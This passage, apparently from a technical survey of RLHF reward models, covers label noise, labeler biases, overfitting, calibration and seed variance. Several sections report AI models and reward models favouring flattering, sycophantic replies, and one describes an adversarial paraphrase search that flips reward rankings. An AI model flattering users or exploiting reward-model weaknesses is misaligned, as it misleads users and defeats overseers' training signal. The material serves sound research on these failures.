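| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and LLMs | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
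| UltraFeedback | An LLM | 6.1% |
| HH | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People, through Reddit scores | 47.8% |

A flag means that the classifier's prediction differed from the label, and the prediction may be wrong. If a dataset is hard to predict, the classifier makes many mistakes and flags many correct labels. SHP's 48% flag rate is about what one would expect if the classifier were guessing almost at random.

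The 39% estimate for HH can't be its share of wrong labels. If 39% of the labels were random mistakes, even a perfect judge of quality would agree with only 61% of the labels, but the reward model that Sharma and colleagues mention agreed with about 72%. The estimate also depends heavily on the method, since Xu and colleagues' relabeling changed only 25% of HH's labels.

Converting pairs to single responses may explain part of the gap between datasets. Pan and colleagues score one response at a time and classify it as good or bad. That suits HelpSteer, whose annotators rated each response on a scale, but HH contains only comparisons. Its 321,600 samples are about twice its number of pairs, which suggests that each pair became one "good" response and one "bad" one. But a comparison only ranks two responses, so both can be poor or both excellent. A classifier that sees the responses separately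 would disagree with many labels that were correct as comparisons.

### Length and formatting

Collecting many labels partly cancels out random mistakes but not biases that labelers share, which may even raise the agreement rate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many labelers' choices in the same direction, but have not yet tested this. Researchers have much more evidence about biases toward particular kinds of response.

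These biases are hard to measure because a longer answer may also be a better one. To address this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, and they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data from Skywork, scored it.

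The reward models scored the list-formatted version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Their preference for lists mostly reproduced that of people, who chose the formatted version about as often. People also favored lists in the training data, where they chose the list-formatted response in 65.5% of the pairs that had only one.

On the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time, mostly by giving a higher score to the version people liked less. When only one of two responses in the training data contained jargon, people had chosen it only 54.4% of the time. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

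Part of this amplification would happen even with a perfectly fitted reward model. Suppose people choose a list over equally good prose 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct score gap is the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. A reward model with this gap predicts the 55% correctly, but it scores the list higher every time. A policy trained on these scores is rewarded for using lists in every answer, although 45% of people would have chosen the prose.

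### Confidence

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested the effect of tone by varying the assertiveness of generated responses. People preferred more assertive responses, and tone also affected how well they spotted errors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarizes the result as people judging assertive responses to be more factual than they were.

Checking facts takes time, and labelers often don't do it. Anthropic's researchers told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

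Reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) says they should rank direct correct answers first, then correct answers that express uncertainty, then uncertain wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. Every reward model tested scored direct wrong answers above uncertain wrong ones. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Without human judgments of the same answers, it's hard to say whether the reward models reproduced a human bias or amplified it.

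### Agreement with the user

A response is sycophantic if it agrees with the user when it should correct them. Sharma and colleagues made the best-known case that human labels encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from HH in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as the large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

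Their second test used 266 common misconceptions. A language model wrote persuasive replies that agreed with each misconception, and the researchers kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these sycophantic replies above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access mostly preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So people also sometimes prefer the sycophantic reply, although these replies were unusually persuasive and Claude 2's reward model was trained partly on AI labels.

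Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, argue that earlier work overstated the human bias because it counted justified agreement as bias. They had an LLM grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set, the LLM matched human judges about 92% of the time. In HH, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

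Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. Their results for Chatbot Arena are less reassuring. The gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, compared with 14.2 for valid factual claims. In HH, it was only 3.4 points for invalid moral claims, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The bias seems to depend on who the labelers are and what they are asked to do. Even a preference for justified agreement could be a problem, because a reward model might learn from it that agreement is good in general.

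Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when labels produce a reward that favors agreement. For every comparison between an agreeing response and a correcting one, they convert the agreeing response's chance of winning into log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds equal the gap between the two responses' rewards, so the reward favors agreement on average exactly when the average of the log-odds is positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still receive the lower reward on average. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth. The log-odds are +0.41 nine times and −4.6 once, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favors correction.

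They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. A reward model can therefore score correction higher on most questions and still make a policy more sycophantic on a large minority of them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users.

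### Cleaning the labels

Most methods for cleaning preference data flag labels that conflict with other labels. This works well on random mistakes, but it can also delete minority views, because people with unusual opinions produce conflicting labels too.

This risk is clearest in relabeling by model vote, which Xu and colleagues used and which Skywork's curation resembles. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer brief ones. A reward model fitted to all the labels learns a score gap of about 0.85, which reflects that split. If the developer then reverses every label that conflicts with the model, no label favors brief answers, so the next reward model can keep widening the gap. Its accuracy on test labels cleaned in the same way approaches 100%, and only the original labels would show that 30% of labelers disagree.

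Filtering removes suspect labels instead of reversing them. OpenAI's summarization team found that this generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out, and removing the labelers who agreed least with others didn't help. Other projects filter by the strength of the preference. Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest preference rating, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only "much better" judgments, which reduced 673 preferences to 291. The remaining labels are more consistent, but they give the reward model few examples of close calls, and a policy's own responses are often close in quality.

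Label smoothing deletes nothing. It treats every label as slightly uncertain, for example as 90% likely to be right. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, and $\varepsilon$ is the assumed error rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so the model has no reason to push the scores further apart. This limits the harm from any one wrong label and makes it harder for the model to memorize noise. It treats a clear-cut pair and a coin flip alike, though, and it can't correct a shared bias. If labelers favor long answers, smoothing shrinks the reward for length but leaves it positive.

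Noise-robust losses are designed to reduce the effect of bad labels during training. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, identifies labels that conflict with the model's predictions for similar texts. It matches each labeled example with a prediction and gives the pair a mismatch score, which is higher when the texts differ more or the label is further from the prediction. It then excludes the examples with the highest scores from training. The share it excludes equals Cleanlab's estimate of the noise, which on HH would mean discarding 39% of the data.

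Pan and colleagues tested the method by flipping up to 20% of the labels in three datasets at random. It performed well, and worked best when the share it discarded was close to the share they had flipped. But random flips are the easiest kind of noise to find, because the labels on similar texts are mostly right. The method would have trouble distinguishing those flips from the labels of a group that consistently prefers brief answers. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the examples it keeps, not how well the reward model serves the people whose labels it dropped.

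Shared biases need a different remedy, because labelers who share a bias don't contradict each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response exaggerated a biased feature, such as jargon. This reduced the reward models' average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The original reward models had favored lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so the extra pairs pushed them too far against both. A developer who uses this method has to decide which preferences are biases, and people who find lists easier to read may get fewer of them.

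Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false claim. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the resulting policy as little as possible. Applying the penalty requires a detector that recognizes false claims and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

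Developers can check whether cleaning has removed minority views if they keep the original labels and an anonymous ID for each labeler. If a cleaning method removes 5% of most people's labels but 40% of a few people's, those few may be careless, or they may have different preferences. Asking them to label some of the same pairs again would help to tell which, since careless labelers should often contradict themselves. If they are consistent, their labels should stay in the data, and the developer then has to decide how to combine labels from people who disagree.

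## Overfitting when the reward model is fitted

A network overfits when it learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Reward models overfit easily because they have billions of parameters and each label contains very little information. A label records which of two responses won, but not why, so it contains at most one bit. In InstructGPT's data, the 36 preference pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain at most 18.5 bits, because there are only 362,880 ways to rank nine responses. Even if all 33,000 prompts had come with nine responses, the rankings would have fitted into a file of about 76 kilobytes, while the reward model had 6 billion parameters. A network that large can find something distinctive in almost any response, such as an unusual phrase, and learn to associate it with winning or losing.

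### Why a single label has no best-fitting gap

The Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, depends only on the gap $\Delta$ by which the preferred response outscores the other. The loss is about 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling but never reaches zero, so a wider gap always fits the label better.

If a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favors one response, the loss is lowest when that response's reward is higher by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gap is finite if the labels disagree; it is 0.85 when seven people out of ten prefer the same response. But most pairs have only one label, so the share is 100% and the best-fitting gap is infinite.

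*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates overfitting with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between A and B. C has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison with A, and if it does, the best-fitting score for C is infinitely far above A's. A policy trained on these scores without a KL penalty would then always choose C.

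In real networks, the reward gap stays finite because training stops after a limited number of steps, and each step shrinks as the model gives less probability to the response labeled worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining", since training concentrates on the pairs that the model hasn't yet fitted. But mislabeled pairs are among the hardest to fit. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model favors the better response by 3 points on every pair. A correctly labeled pair then has a gradient weight of 0.05 and a mislabeled one has a weight of 0.95, so the mislabeled pairs supply about 69% of the total.

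If the network could use only general qualities of the responses, the loss would be lowest at a reward gap of 2.2, which correctly predicts 90% agreement. A network that can memorize individual pairs can lower the loss further by widening the gap on the correctly labeled pairs and reversing it on the mislabeled ones.

### Scores for different prompts

The loss also leaves part of every score undetermined. Take any number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt. The gap stays the same:

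$$\big[r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

Suppose a reward model gives two recipes 8 and 7, and two answers to a legal question 2 and 1. Adding 100 to both legal answers would fit the labels equally well. The model's scores therefore don't show that the recipes are better than the legal answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". The labels don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which depends on the network's starting weights and on how it generalizes from one prompt to another.

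The per-prompt constants do no harm when a developer compares responses to the same prompt, as in best-of-n sampling. They also cancel when a developer compares two policies' average scores on the same set of prompts, but not when the policies answer different prompts. The constants also affect fixed cutoffs, so a developer who keeps every response that scores above 5 could keep all the recipes and none of the legal answers.

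Combining several reward models needs similar care. If a developer averages their scores for each response, the constants average to another constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. If the developer takes the lowest score instead, a model whose constant is 100 points higher than the others' has almost no effect, because its score is almost never the lowest. The shift that gave InstructGPT's example answers an average score of 0 doesn't solve this, because it subtracts the same number on every prompt.

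### How many passes over the data

Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data when they shuffled all the comparisons together. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on it up to eight separate times in one pass. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch, so that they contribute to a single update. They also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. The network then had to process each response only once, which saved a lot of compute, and it predicted held-out labels much better.

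Even with this remedy, they trained for only one epoch, which became standard practice. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by up to 50% made little difference, but further epochs clearly raised the loss on held-out data.

Zhu and colleagues offer a reason why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, a single training step moves each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In their example, A should beat B about 731 times out of 1,000. Even if A loses its one comparison with C, it has 461 more wins than losses, while C has only one more win than losses. A therefore still scores highest, whereas full training would have put C infinitely far ahead. The early scores are still inaccurate, because C ends up far above B although the two are equally good. This happens because B has lost so often and C has been compared only once.

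Something similar probably happens in a language model. A feature that appears in thousands of pairs, such as a bulleted list, affects the scores early in training, while memorizing one response's odd phrasing takes longer. Stopping training early would then limit memorization but not the biases that labelers share, which the network would learn first.

More recent results suggest that the one-epoch rule is less firm. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who introduced a benchmark for reward models in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models with various learning rates and numbers of epochs. For each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, they picked the model with the best benchmark score, and eight of those 18 models had trained for two epochs. Several of the reward models that worked well with PPO had also trained for more than one epoch.

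This shows that a second epoch is often harmless, but not that it usually helps. If half the runs had used two epochs and the second made no difference, about nine of the 18 winners would have used two anyway. The winners could also differ from the runs they beat in learning rate or seed. And the benchmark mostly measures accuracy, so it could miss a second epoch that made the model overconfident without changing its rankings.

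The two findings may be compatible, because the amount of fitting in an epoch varies. Two epochs with small steps can change a network less than one epoch with large steps, and a clean dataset leaves fewer wrong labels to memorize. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) reports training a reward model for 30 epochs on 6,821 pairs and choosing the best model by its performance on a separate development set. The long schedule therefore doesn't show that 30 epochs helped.

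### Penalties on the scores

Developers can also change the loss so that very wide gaps stop paying off. A simple way is to penalize large scores:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\lambda\,\big(r(x,y_w)^2+r(x,y_l)^2\big).$$

With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best gap for a single label is finite, about 3.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and about 1.6 when it is 0.1. The penalty also fixes the prompt constants, because it is smallest when the two scores in a pair are equally far above and below zero. Scores still aren't comparable between prompts, because a pair of excellent answers to one prompt and a pair of terrible answers to another would both be centered on zero.

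Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, penalize the average score instead. Their method, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, takes a batch of $B$ pairs and adds the square of the average of all $2B$ scores to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})+r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^{2}.$$

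The new penalty was meant to control the network's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the final layer computes each score. During ordinary training, the final layer's weights stayed about the same size while the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses moved further apart. The penalty made the hidden states vary less in size, including on prompts and responses that the network had not seen.

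It's not obvious why, because the formula doesn't limit the gap directly. A pair scored +50 and −50 has an average of zero and adds nothing to the penalty. Hong and colleagues say that the penalty pulls on each response in proportion to its own score, which would limit extreme scores. But differentiating their formula gives a pull proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every score in the batch. The penalty's direct effect is to keep the overall average near zero. Because batches contain random mixtures of prompts, it also weakly discourages large differences between prompt constants. Any effect on the gaps must be indirect.

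Hong and colleagues trained reward models on about 51,000 pairs and tested them on seen and unseen prompts, with responses from seen and unseen language models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the labels. The penalized models agreed with ArmoRM best in all four settings. A loss that pushed scores further apart did worse than the standard loss, while one that stopped rewarding gaps beyond a fixed size sometimes did better. These results support the idea that very wide gaps are harmful, at least when a model supplies the labels.

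They also trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork's preference data and compared it with Skywork's own published model on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs differ only subtly.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
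| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs by 7.9 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 6.5, leaving the overall score unchanged. Skywork's model may differ from the others in more than the penalty, but the steady trend as the penalty grows suggests that the penalty caused most of the change. Whether this is an improvement depends on which kind of pair the reward model will be used on.

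*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a different penalty, based on KL divergence, and proves that the best predicted probability for a pair then stays strictly between 0 and 1. The proof covers only how well the model's outputs fit the training loss, although the paper presents it as a guarantee against overoptimization. A model that avoids extreme predictions can still rank new responses wrongly.

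### Softer labels and early stopping

Label smoothing also makes the best gap for a single label finite. If the assumed error rate is $\varepsilon$, this gap is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ for every pair. A 10% error rate gives a gap of 2.2, which is too wide for a pair that splits people 60 to 40 (the correct gap is 0.4) and too narrow for one on which 99% agree (4.6).

Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, adjusts each label separately. Each label starts as $y=1$, meaning that the labeler's choice is certain to be right. After each epoch, the method moves the label toward the model's own prediction:

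$$y_{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,y_{\text{old}}+\beta\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how far the label moves and is not the KL penalty coefficient. Zhu and colleagues used 0.7. If the model gives the labeler's choice a 60% chance after the first epoch, the label drops from 1 to 0.72. If the model gives it only a 20% chance, the label drops to 0.44 and slightly favors the other response. A wrong label can therefore lose its influence before the network memorizes it. However, a correct label from someone with unusual preferences can lose its influence in the same way, as it can with relabeling by model vote.

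Zhu and colleagues tested the method on prompts and responses from Anthropic's HH data, using reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained with the standard loss began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with smoothing, the loss on test pairs kept falling until training converged. Policies trained against the smoothed reward models also kept improving, while those trained against the standard models started to get worse after a few thousand steps.

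The labels in this test came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which also scored the policies. They followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the noise was random and the labels had none of the human inconsistencies that the formula leaves out. Training with this method must also still be stopped in time. In the simplified version that Zhu and colleagues analyze, the process settles only when the gap is zero and the label is 0.5, so running it for too long would erase real preferences.

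Early stopping needs no change to the loss. The developer regularly measures the loss on held-out pairs and keeps the version of the model with the lowest value. Zhu and colleagues did this for both methods. Early stopping works only if the held-out pairs are new to the model. If some comparisons of a response are in the training data and others are in the held-out set, a model that has memorized the response will appear to generalize. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by splitting their data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both sets.

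Held-out loss isn't always the best guide to when to stop training. In the imitation step before reward modeling, Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss rose after one epoch, but people preferred the responses of models trained for longer. They trained those models for 16 epochs. They report no similar test for reward models, so it's unclear whether some overfitting would be worth accepting there too.

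### What held-out accuracy misses

Held-out accuracy falls if memorized details make the model rank new pairs wrongly, but it doesn't change if the score gaps become too wide while the rankings stay the same. For example, a reward model that scores one response 0.85 above the other in every held-out pair predicts a 70% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. If it ranks 70% of the pairs correctly, its confidence is justified. Multiplying all its scores by 4 widens the gap to 3.4 and raises the predicted probability to 97%, but accuracy stays at 70%. The average loss rises from 0.61 to 1.05, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score.

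A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make the predicted choice. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed rate:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed rate}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\big|,$$

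where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The error is 0 for the original model in the example and 27 percentage points for the stretched one. *RewardUQ* (2026) counts each pair twice, once in each order, so that the result doesn't depend on which response comes first.

Miscalibration matters for training a policy because the KL-penalized objective uses the size of the gap between scores. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 1. At a gap of 0.85, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 70% of the time. At 3.4, it gives that response 97% of the time. Multiplying every score by 4 has the same effect as dividing the penalty strength by 4, so a developer could undo it by raising the penalty. Raising the penalty doesn't work when overfitting has stretched some gaps much more than others. Best-of-n sampling uses only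 the ranking, so stretching every gap equally doesn't affect it.

It is less clear how closely calibration follows accuracy in practice. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured both for Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. In the categories they used, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and they converted the four scores into probabilities of being correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

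Some of this correlation would arise even if no model were better than another at judging its own uncertainty. If two models are both 95% confident, the one that is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 5 points and the one that is right 70% of the time has an error of 25. The formula in the paper's appendix is also puzzling because it divides each score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley–Terry scores can be negative and need to be exponentiated first. If the calculation followed the printed formula, the errors would be hard to interpret. The test also uses correct answers instead of human votes, so it can't show whether a 70% prediction means that 70% of people would agree.

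Good calibration isn't enough either. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair. It is perfectly calibrated when each pair is counted in both orders, but it's useless for training. Developers therefore need to check both accuracy and calibration, which both affect held-out loss. If a model ranks well but the gaps between its scores are all too wide by the same factor, a developer can correct its confidence without changing any ranking by dividing every score by the number that minimizes loss on held-out pairs. In the example that number is 4, which is only known to be right for responses like those in the held-out pairs.

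## Why reward models trained on the same data disagree

Two reward models can fit the same preference pairs equally well and still score new responses very differently. Suppose the longer response in every pair is also the more accurate one. One model might learn to reward length and another to reward accuracy. Both would rank every training pair correctly, and every held-out pair too, because those come from the same source. But they would disagree about whether a long, wrong answer is better than a short, right one, a comparison that never appears in the data.

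Many models fit the same data equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and the training procedure doesn't determine which of them a developer gets. Researchers call this underspecification. The result can depend on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

### The seed experiments

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the seed matters. They used T5, a Google language model, in three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and pretrained five copies of each size from scratch on the same collection of web text. The copies differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each copy read. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

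Two of the three tasks used human preferences, one from the TL;DR summaries and the other from the helpfulness part of HH. In the third, the models learned to predict whether a summary was consistent with its source article.

Held-out accuracy barely varied. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR and 69.2% on helpfulness, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The models differed when they were used to pick the best of several responses from a policy. The table shows how often two of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the same summary.

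| Summaries to choose from | Chance | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 26.2% | 43.3% |

When reward models pretrained with different random seeds each chose from the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both preference tasks and at every model size. Larger models didn't agree more often on summaries, and the smallest models picked the same summary in 44.7% of cases.

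Reward models may choose different responses that are about equally good, so comparing their scores is more informative than comparing their choices. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with a different pretraining seed gave the same summaries an average of 2.35. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore remained when these models did the scoring, and the rest was specific to the model that picked the summaries. With models that shared its pretraining seed, 89% of the improvement remained.

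Every 2,000 steps of RLHF, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. Some of this disagreement could be harmless, because a heavily trained policy may write five very similar summaries, which are hard to rank consistently. But that wouldn't explain why models with different pretraining seeds agreed less than models that shared a seed.

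Newer reward models also vary with the seed, mainly on fine distinctions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports five training runs that differed only in their seed. Scores on RewardBench 2, which run from 0 to 1, varied by about 0.011 overall but by 0.072 on Ties, the part that tests how models handle several equally good answers. Hardware differences alone produced a spread of 0.008 on Ties.

### What a reward model inherits from its base model

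Developers normally start from an existing language model, and the choice of that model matters more than the random seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each reward model scored words as possible answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower.

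In one case, a developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

The base models already differed in this way before any preference training, in the probabilities they assigned to the same words. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again. They describe it as "surprisingly durable".

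One-word answers are probably rare in preference data, so the labels do little to determine their scores, which depend more on what the network learned in pretraining. Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer, and the effect may be smaller on ordinary responses. Malik and colleagues found a slight effect on ordinary responses. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers separated the models by training data.

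### Ten scores for one response

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) compared ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. They first trained one reward model, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network and attached nine more scoring heads, or final layers, each with about 2,000 weights. Finally, they trained all ten heads on the same data for another half epoch.

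The heads then scored responses from four sections of RewardBench. In every section, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-point gap between two responses means an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan also compared the heads' score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, to check that the heads didn't differ only by constants, which don't affect rankings. The gaps varied substantially too, which rules out constant offsets as the only difference, but the heads could still differ only in scale. If one head gives a gap of 1 and another a gap of 3, they still rank the pair the same way. Counting how often the heads reversed each other's rankings would have tested disagreement more directly.

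The shared network makes the spread harder to interpret. Fitting a head to a frozen network is a convex problem, so different runs can't get stuck in separate local solutions. Ten heads trained for long enough should give nearly the same scores to responses like those in the data. Much of the spread probably came from the random starting weights, because half an epoch of small steps was too little training to remove those differences. All ten heads also share the same pretraining, so the design leaves out differences in pretraining, the largest source of disagreement that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

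### Sensitivity to rewording

A single reward model can reverse its own ranking when someone rewords the responses. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing both responses or adding typos or quotation marks. Ten top reward models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which shows that some reward models were relying on the format to pick the correct solution.

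To repair this, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently.

| Section of RewardBench | Standard model, original text | Standard model, altered text | Repaired model, original text | Repaired model, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
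| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The repair also helped with alterations other than paraphrases, although the model had never been trained on them. It somewhat reduced accuracy on the original text in every section, and in the safety section it reduced accuracy on the altered text too. When the reward models were used to optimize a policy's outputs, those optimized with the repaired model won up to 59% of comparisons against those optimized with the standard model.

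Paraphrases found by deliberate search flip far more of a reward model's rankings than ordinary paraphrases do. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search that starts with pairs the model ranks correctly. The search finds the five tokens in each response that most affect the score, has GPT-4o rephrase the text at those points, and repeats this until the ranking flips, up to 15 times. On harmlessness pairs from HH, it flipped 41.0% of the correct rankings by Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and 37.8% of those by its 4-billion-parameter model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into false answers, it flipped 63.1% and 64.1%, respectively.

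Ordinary paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' standard model by only 5 to 12 points. The larger Skywork model had also ranked just 61.9% of the HH pairs correctly to begin with, so many of its correct rankings probably rested on score differences small enough for a minor change to reverse.

The same researchers added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, which flipped 36.0% of the larger model's correct rankings on HH. This test is less convincing because a warning that an answer may be harmful adds to the meaning, and people might react to it too.

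Their repair uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the reward model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One version suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most in altered text. On the larger Skywork model, it restored 29.5% of the HH rankings that paraphrasing had flipped, but made 14.2% of the rankings on unaltered text wrong. The other version learns a correction to the score from all the features. It restored 20.5% of the flipped rankings and made 6.2% of those on unaltered text wrong. For text with added warnings and endorsements, it restored 81.3% of the flipped rankings, or 68.7% when the phrases were absent from its training data.

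Reward models can also miss changes in wording that do alter the meaning. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired similar prompts, such as one asking what "RAM" stands for and one asking about "ROM". They checked whether a reward model scored the right answer above the answer to the other question. Models built on LLaMA-7B did so 53.6% of the time, although they averaged 75.6% on ordinary test pairs. A majority vote of three of the researchers was right in 82.8% of cases.

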